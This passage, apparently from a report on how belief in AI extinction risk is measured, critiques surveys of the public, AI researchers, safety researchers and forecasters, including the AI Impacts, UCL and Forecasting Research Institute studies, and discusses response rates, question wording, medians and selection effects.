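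Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had known little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them, but this group is too small to show anything about experts. People with different levels of familiarity had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers' increases didn't simply bring them level with the others. However, the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who found the talk eye-opening might have been more inclined to say they had known little before.

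The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how many of these people would have changed their answers after an hour of thinking about the question on their own. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The comparison also leaves out the 40 people who answered only the first survey. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported shift is too large. Randomly inviting half the audience to answer before the talk and the other half afterwards would have dealt with some of these problems, but not with the pressure to agree.

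These people had also chosen to attend, and the question was conditional on AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A person who expects governments to step in could answer 80% to this question and still have a P(doom) of 30%.

The Harvard result is compatible with the weak effect of longer descriptions in Clearer Thinking's study and the lack of a clear effect from ten minutes with a chatbot. An hour of argument by a committed speaker is a much stronger intervention than a paragraph, and it addresses the belief directly. But only a randomised version of the event could show how much of the six-point rise was due to the arguments.

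### Differences in belief or in how people answer

If men and women both write 2% when they mean one in a million, both figures are far too high, but the comparison between them is still fair. The trouble starts when groups use the scale differently, because then

gap in answers = gap in beliefs + gap in habits

and a survey only measures the left-hand side. Suppose graduates and non-graduates all think that the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, but γ in the formula above is 0.5 for graduates and 0.4 for everyone else. The graduates will report about 1% and the others about 2.5%. A journalist could then write that people without a degree think extinction two and a half times as likely, although the two groups agree completely.

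This is most worrying when the predictor is education, because schooling probably affects how people handle percentages. The Swedish finding that less educated people were more often ambivalent about AI is less vulnerable to this problem, because that survey didn't ask for a probability.

Among people who think extinction very unlikely, differences in how they report probabilities could explain all of a gap in P(doom) between groups. These differences matter less when counting people who hold AI-doom belief, because ordinary rounding doesn't turn 1 in 10,000 into 60%. But some people write 50% for "don't know", and if a researcher counts everyone at 50% or above as a believer, a group with more of these people will seem to contain more believers.

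Verbal scales have a similar weakness. The 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on extinction in the October Ipsos poll may partly reflect a greater readiness among Democrats to rate any danger from AI as high. This habit could account for as much as 13 points, since the gaps on inequality (30 points) and on losing the ability to make decisions (13 points) are at least that large. Beliefs about extinction would then explain only three points of the extinction gap. The habit probably contributes much less, since Democrats may well be more worried about losing the ability to make decisions too.

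Pollsters could measure these habits by including a few questions with known answers. If people without a degree overstated the risk of death by lightning two and a half times as much as graduates did, a similar gap in P(doom) would not be evidence that they feared AI more.

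## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers' answers about extinction also depend on how the question is worded. The best-known surveys of their views are by AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The press usually reduces the results to one number, as in Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* (2024). That 5% is a median, and individual answers vary widely.

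### Who AI Impacts invited

Grace's team emails people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two surveys covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added three more conferences and a journal. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 emails bounced, 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) replied. The team offered everyone $50 to reply because a pilot had shown that the reward made people much more likely to do so.

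AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed the replies of people it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of the total, which left 1,580. If the same share of the whole mailing list was invited by mistake, the response rate among the intended group was still about 10%.

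| Survey | Who received an invitation | Replies analysed | Response rate | Chance of extinction or disempowerment, general wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | Not asked |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at the same two conferences | 738 | About 17% | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
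| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | 10% | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The response rates for 2016 and 2022 come from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a statement on methods that Grace published in October 2025 in reply to critics. Expanding from two venues to six probably made little difference to the results, because NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample had very similar opinions to the other respondents.

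These results are a poor guide to what researchers think now. The newest answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 published AI researchers in early October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative effect in the long run. Even for a random sample, the margin of error on the first figure would be about nine points, so the poll can't show whether opinion has changed.

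### Four questions about catastrophe

AI Impacts asks about catastrophe in two ways. It asks all respondents about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues define as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines will one day exist, respondents divide 100% probability among several outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

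Each respondent also gets one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 answers were:

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment (the general wording) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
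| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The answers to the first two questions are inconsistent. The mean probability was 3.2 points higher for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one way the second could happen. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% range for the difference is about 0.9 to 5.5 points. The means differed in the same direction in 2022 (20.5% against 15.7%), although fewer than 170 people answered each version that year. Mentioning a cause may make extinction seem more likely by making it easier to imagine.

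The last row is also odd because its question produced the lowest mean, although assuming that machines will outdo people at everything should, if anything, raise the chance of a catastrophe. Respondents to this question had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which leaves less for the worst one. The other questions had a single empty box, which makes it easier for someone who has no idea to write 50%. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions mostly consistent, which is fair if one looks only at the medians.

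Few researchers held AI-doom beliefs in the strict sense, that a catastrophe is more likely than not, on any of the four questions. In 2023, only one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 25% or more. In Portfolio's combined results for the three extinction questions in 2024, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. That 26% includes people who answered 30% or 40%, so the share who answered above 50% must be smaller.

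In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Respondents may have doubted that AI would act to gain power. Of the eleven traits Grace and colleagues asked about, this was the only one that the median respondent thought AI systems in 2043 were less likely than not to have.

### Why the mean is three times the median

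Imagine ten researchers who give these answers to the general wording:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 78%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. AI Impacts got the same median and mean in 2023. Four of the ten invented respondents say 10% or more, which is close to the real share of between 41% and 51%, depending on the question.

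The mean is higher than the median because an answer can be at most five points below the median but more than 90 points above it. The 78% answer makes up nearly half of the sum of all the answers. Without it, the mean would be 9.3% and the median would still be 5%. If the three most worried researchers had all answered 100%, the mean would be 32.4% and the median would not change.

The median correctly shows that a researcher in the middle of the field thinks a catastrophe unlikely, but if it is reported as the expert view, readers may conclude that researchers agree on about 5%, when only two of these ten gave that answer. The mean is more useful to someone who needs a single probability, perhaps to decide how much to spend on prevention, but has no idea which of the ten to trust. If they picked one at random to believe, the chance of catastrophe would average 16.2%. But a few high answers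 strongly affect the mean, and some of them may have meant "don't know".

Journalists have muddled these figures. IFLScience called the 5% median the "mean prediction". Semafor reported that a majority thought there was a 5% chance, and that nearly 58% agreed AI could trigger catastrophic consequences. The 57.8% were respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, including any who thought there was a 95% chance it wouldn't happen.

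The size of the trend also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. Between 2023 and 2024, the median for the general wording doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. If the two researchers in the example who said 5% had said 10% instead, the median would have doubled and the mean would have risen by one percentage point.

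Even the rise in the mean could be due to chance. If about half of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question in 2024 got the general wording, as in 2023, the margin of error on the 2.1-point rise is also about 2.1 points. The medians have hardly changed over a longer period. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median of 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome, the same as in 2016. It also mentions a similar question by Zhang and colleagues that produced a median of 2%.

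### Region, gender and earlier thought

AI Impacts reports that researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia gave a higher median probability of human extinction or disempowerment than other researchers. They also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier. The two results may be connected, because researchers who expect very powerful machines sooner may also think there is less time to make them safe.

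Women in this sample generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad, so they were probably less likely to be very worried or to expect a utopia. A question about only whether AI is good or bad would not reveal this difference.

The researchers who had thought most about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates that were similar to the others' or somewhat higher. Among those who had thought about these effects only a little or very little, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

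AI Impacts also reports that the median was at least 5% among researchers in industry and in academia, and among those who had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia. This shows that the concern isn't confined to one group, but the groups could still differ, with a median of 5% in one and 10% in another. The statement includes no figures by seniority.

### Funding and framing

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' objections to AI Impacts' survey in early 2024. Some researchers suspected that the interests of AI Impacts' funders had shaped the questions. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

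In the statement on methods, Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so her team doesn't need to please anyone. Much of the money pays respondents $50 each to raise the response rate. She adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to funders to introduce it.

A survey can be slanted without anyone being dishonest. People who think extinction is an important subject will write questions about it, and respondents who keep seeing the word may start to take it more seriously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a survey invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people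 at every task, which not every researcher expects.

Dietterich's objection to that assumption applies to the question about long-run outcomes but not to the three extinction questions, which ask only about future AI advances. The long-run question had the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

On the repeated mention of extinction, AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents were asked about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Comparing the two halves' answers could show whether the order matters, but the statement doesn't include the result of such a comparison.

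Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions don't specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it would be capable of. This is a reasonable objection if the aim is to estimate the risk. But adding such details might not have lowered the estimates, because respondents gave higher ones when the question mentioned loss of control. Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously.

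### How much could the 10% response rate hide?

A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected nonresponse bias, because many researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

AI Impacts replies first that a 15% response rate is normal. One review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The rate is indeed normal, but that is not very reassuring, since nonresponse could bias all those surveys too.

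Grace's other replies are better. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people who ignored it didn't know the survey asked about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Some of the people invited may have recognised Grace's name or AI Impacts. But in 2016, when fewer people had heard of either and the response rate was somewhat higher, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was the same.

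The most convincing check is on respondents who had thought little about the subject. Hardly any of them can have replied to raise the alarm, but their median was still 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, which limits the number of committed safety researchers in the sample.

This check can't show whether sceptics are underrepresented. A researcher who has thought hard about extinction and considers it nonsense may refuse to take part, as Dietterich did after reading the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 out of many thousands used it. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent possible consequences of such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down, but so few volunteers can't show how common that motive is.

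The sample included many sceptics, and respondents did not answer as activists would have. In 2023, 38% said they would be most optimistic if AI progress sped up, and 35% if it slowed down. 55% thought concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that most demographic groups replied at similar rates, but women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate. Since women are about a tenth of the field, they made up about 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%. If their average estimate were ten points lower than men's, this underrepresentation would have raised the overall mean by about a third of a point. People who had studied in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. Their estimates were higher, so their lower response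 rate would have lowered the results slightly.

None of this rules out a difference of opinion between people of the same gender and background who did and didn't reply. The size of the possible error can still be worked out for a given assumption. In 2024, 10% of those invited replied, and 51% of these put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Suppose nonrespondents were only half as likely to do so (25.5%). The share among everyone invited would be

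0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 25.5% = 5.1% + 22.95% ≈ 28%

Out of 1,000 people invited, 100 reply, and 51 of these put the risk at 10% or more. For the true share to be as low as 28%, only about 230 of the 900 who don't reply could hold the same view. The response rate would then be 18% among people who hold this view (51 of 281) and 7% among those who don't (49 of 719). The worried would have to be nearly three times as likely to answer an email that didn't mention risk. That difference seems too large, so the true share is probably above 28%.

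But the true share could be lower than 28%. If none of the nonrespondents put the chance at 10% or more, the share would be only about 5%, and if all of them did, it would be about 95%. The survey data alone can't exclude either extreme. The calculation that gives 28% gives about 14% when applied to the 26% who put the chance at 25% or more. A response rate of 15%, as in 2023, would raise the 28% only to 29%.

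Another problem is that the venues AI Impacts recruits from don't include the main conferences on AI ethics, as Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted in Scientific American. She had also ignored her own invitation, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email.

### Outcomes in one question, and guesses about the future

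The extinction questions also count permanent and severe disempowerment, so someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that humanity survives without control of its future should answer 10%. A headline writer may then report a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which is ten times that person's estimate.

AI Impacts accepts this criticism. Grace says her team wanted to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity, and that nobody knows how respondents divide their estimates among those outcomes. She thinks literal extinction may be a small part of the total, partly because some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments. Combining the outcomes matters little for a study of AI-doom belief, which covers both, but it means the surveys can't show how many researchers expect AI to kill everyone.

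Researchers may also be bad at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they put the date by which machines could do every occupation at 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to justify. The form of the question also had a large effect. People asked for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% gave dates about 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by a given year gave answers that implied 34 years.

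Grace replies that governments have to act on someone's guess about the future, and that researchers' guesses are better than many of the alternatives, though she doesn't claim they are accurate. She also argues that the surveys disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. This second argument holds even if researchers are bad at forecasting, because it only requires them to report their own opinions correctly.

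AI researchers may report their estimates in misleading units, however. Graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's test gave far lower estimates when they answered in odds beside a list of rare events, and AI Impacts considers whether AI researchers would too. Grace argues that someone who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that such confusion can't explain all the answers of 10% or 50%. She adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have presumably seen other small probabilities, don't give lower estimates. These arguments are sensible, but the next survey could get much better evidence by giving a random half of its sample the odds format and the list.

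### What worries researchers most

The sharpest contrast with AI Impacts' results comes from University College London. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. The team asked an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", then read the answers and sorted 3,718 of them by topic. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, with little difference between industry and academia. Karanam concludes that researchers are mostly not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios.

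That conclusion is right, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because the two teams asked about different things. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may well worry most about misinformation, since it is already happening and she probably can't do much about extinction. Similarly, most American voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely didn't name AI as a top political issue.

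AI Impacts, a survey team that effective altruists helped to fund, found that researchers put the dangers in a similar order, and that extinction isn't what concerns them most. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% of AI Impacts' respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said it of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

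The 3.4% depends on how the London team defined its categories. It counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), though all three may involve people losing control of AI. The percentages for all topics add up to about 137%, so some answers were counted under more than one topic. The combined share for these three could therefore be anywhere from 4.0% to 8.4%. At 8.4%, the group would rank fourth, just behind misinformation. That comparison is a little unfair, because it would be equally reasonable to merge malicious use with misuse. Still, existential risk missed the top ten partly because related worries were counted separately.

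Nonresponse is an even bigger concern here than in the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts puts the London response rate at 4% and adds that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts has an interest in making a rival survey look weak, but with a rate that low, the people who replied could differ a great deal from the rest, and nobody knows in which direction. Researchers annoyed by talk of extinction may have welcomed the chance to complain about it, and 5.1% of the answers were about hype.

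Karanam writes that the answers are valuable for showing how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions. They would have been more useful for both purposes if each respondent had also estimated P(doom). If the people who named misinformation had given a median of 5%, like AI Impacts' respondents, that would show they took the risk of extinction seriously but worried more about misinformation. If they had said 0%, the two surveys would actually conflict.

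## Which experts and professional groups are most worried

AI Impacts found that AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of human extinction, but its surveys do little to explain why. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether the disagreement is related to how much experts know about AI safety, the study of how to stop AI from causing serious harm. He found that the experts who knew least about AI safety ideas were also the least concerned.

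Field emailed 1,090 people and surveyed 111, a response rate of about 10%. Most of them had published at NeurIPS, one of the conferences that AI Impacts uses. He also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he was working on. The shares he reports for each profession are consistent with 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. His results for safety researchers therefore depend on about eight people, most of them from the same fellowship.

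Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers to six of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
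| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, while the safety researchers' answers were different. Part of the disagreement is about how soon AI will be powerful. Someone who thinks today's methods can produce AGI has more reason to worry now than someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough that may be decades away.

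Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. A person can reasonably take a danger seriously and still think that others exaggerate it. None of the nine statements measured how probable the experts thought a catastrophe was, so the responses can't show how many of them held AI-doom belief.

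Field concludes that experts have two worldviews, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about switching AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

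These correlations show that certain beliefs go together, but they don't show that experts fall into two camps, since traits like height and weight can be correlated without dividing people into two groups. The standard deviation of answers on whether the risks are overstated was 1.19. It would have been about 2 if half of the respondents had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, so many people must have given answers in between.

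### Does knowing more make experts worry more?

Field also asked people how well they knew four AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means of achieving them, such as staying switched on. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

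People who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

The eight safety researchers could have produced most of it. They made up about 9% of the sample, and they were about 1.5 standard deviations less inclined than academics and people in industry to call the risks overstated. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence. Even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among everyone else, the correlation in the whole sample would be about

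−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ −0.18

In that case, the survey's result would mainly reflect safety researchers' familiarity with the terms of their own field and their concern about its subject. Repeating the analysis without them would show whether any of the pattern remains among the other respondents.

Other comparisons also rest on small numbers of people. Only 15% of people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans) thought that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. That 26-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 17 points. People familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AIs will be mere tools (29% against 41%), but there were only about 23 of them, so chance could explain the difference.

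Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed with a statement close to its meaning, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs. Safety researchers differed less from the other respondents on this statement than on any of the other five in the table.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't read the research. It is just as plausible that their opinions come first, and that people who are already worried read about the subject and learn its terms while those who find it silly don't bother. People may also join a group of friends or colleagues who talk about AI risk, and pick up both the terms and the worry from them.

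Field tested whether knowledge raises concern by giving respondents a passage to read. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four passages: a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a well-known warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

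This is only weak evidence against the idea. 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.84 standard deviations or more. That is three times the minimum for Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot experiment. Having everyone's earlier answers made Field's test more sensitive, but it could still easily miss a modest effect. Reading a few pages may also not be enough to change an expert's mind.

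The Harvard audience in 2026 doesn't fit either explanation well. If knowledge caused worry, or worry led people to learn more, those who knew most about the arguments should have arrived with the highest estimates of the risk. They didn't, and according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they tended to leave with lower estimates than the newcomers (a correlation of −0.25). But newcomers who weren't worried had little reason to attend, so there may be a link between knowledge and worry among people in general that didn't show up in this audience.

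In the AI Impacts survey, which has the largest sample, the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave estimates similar to other researchers' or somewhat higher. Knowledge therefore probably has little effect, if any, on the average researcher's concern. To measure the effect, researchers would have to survey students before and after a compulsory course on AI safety and compare them with students who took a different course.

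### How selection makes safety researchers more worried

Worried people are more likely to choose to work on AI safety. This can raise the field's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe above that of AI researchers overall, even if nobody learns anything or changes their mind. For example, suppose that among 1,000 AI researchers, 900 put the chance at 5% and 100 put it at 40%, for an average of 8.5%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into AI safety, the field will consist of 9 people who say 5% and 20 who say 40%, and its average will be about 29%.

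In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. A quarter of them said 50% or more, and nine said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

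Few groups are as worried as this one, but most attendees didn't think a catastrophe was more likely than not. The question covered catastrophes from any cause. One attendee thought most of the danger of extinction came from events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed, and another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Some said they would not count a future in which AIs were in charge but preserved human values as a catastrophe.

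Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.25 between the expected year and the estimated risk). Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more effort to prevent humans from using AI to seize power permanently, for instance by setting up an authoritarian state. On average, attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by AI itself, mainly because of those who expected AGI later. They were judging where extra money would be most useful, so this doesn't mean they thought an AI takeover was unlikely.

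One critic complained that the organisers invited people partly for sharing a certain outlook, asked them to read memos by prominent people who held it, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that the first point was fair for an event about existential risk, but that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos.

Safety researchers could still be right despite this selection effect. Some may have entered the field because they studied the arguments carefully and found them convincing. But people who studied the same arguments and found them weak mostly went to work on something else, so a survey of the field leaves them out. The 34% average therefore reflects the views of people who take the danger seriously, and can't be used to estimate how many well-informed people do.

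Selection may work in the opposite direction among people who build AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that AI researchers' career choice could bias their estimates of the risk downwards. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to help develop it.

### Specialists and superforecasters

Superforecasters, whose forecasting record is mostly in politics and economics, are a useful comparison because they didn't choose a career in AI. From June to October 2022, 80 of them and 89 experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median forecast of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

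When it announced the results, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that participants who gave high estimates for AI usually gave high ones for pandemics and nuclear war too. That suggests some people are more pessimistic in general. But general pessimism can't fully explain the difference between experts and superforecasters, who were much closer on nuclear war than on AI.

The recruitment of experts explains part of the difference between them and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament also required months of work for uncertain rewards, which may have put off experts with no strong interest in existential risk. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

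The two groups also disagreed about how powerful AI will become. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, guessed that this accounted for about half of their disagreement over AI's impact this century. He wrote that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. When the organisers told superforecasters to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction more than quadrupled, to about 1%. This was still well below the 3% that specialists gave without that assumption.

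Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. Estimates should move closer together when people have the same evidence and take each other's reasoning seriously.

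Several participants blamed the format. They argued in written comments with a dozen or so people they knew mostly by username. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. The organisers also spread the debate across 59 questions, while McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. A deeper problem is that nothing that happened in those four months could prove either side's forecasts for 2100 wrong.

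The same institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so this gap is not typical of specialists and superforecasters in general.

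### Were the worried forecasters more accurate?

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. On the AI questions, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress, but the experts were closer. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

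Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts did worse on climate technology, where they expected faster progress than superforecasters did and were too optimistic. For example, the median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So experts may generally overestimate how fast new technology will progress, and AI may be an exception where progress was rapid.

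The Forecasting Research Institute also found that more accurate forecasters were not more worried, with correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk all close to zero. This is not very surprising, because the forecasters who were most and least worried about AI had agreed on many of the short-run questions. If two people both expect AI to win a maths medal, we can't use the result to tell which of them is right about extinction.

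An earlier measure of skill was how well forecasters predicted other participants' answers. Those who did best gave lower estimates of extinction risk, often ten times lower among the experts. This may be because they had better judgement, or because people with common opinions find it easier to guess what others think, whether or not those opinions are correct.

### When "catastrophic" doesn't mean extinction

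Some expert surveys report high percentages for disasters much smaller than the destruction of society. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments took no extra precautions.

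An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and an outcome could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these figures aren't estimates of extinction risk and can't be compared with P(doom) estimates.

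The threshold for a catastrophe makes a large difference. The experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters in the 2022 tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, gave chances between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Those forecasters were different people answering three years earlier, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. The chances for the 18 risks can't be added up, because a single disaster could belong to several categories.

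Even among these experts, most did not include AI acting on its own when asked to name their three top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the three for 26.8%, the concentration of power for 23.5% and disinformation for 22.1%. Saeri and colleagues had invited 163 of the 272 participants through a list of experts or recommendations from colleagues. The other 109 (40%) nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Participants also rated the severity only of risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more concerned than other experts, particularly about their own subject.

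### Officials and national-security specialists

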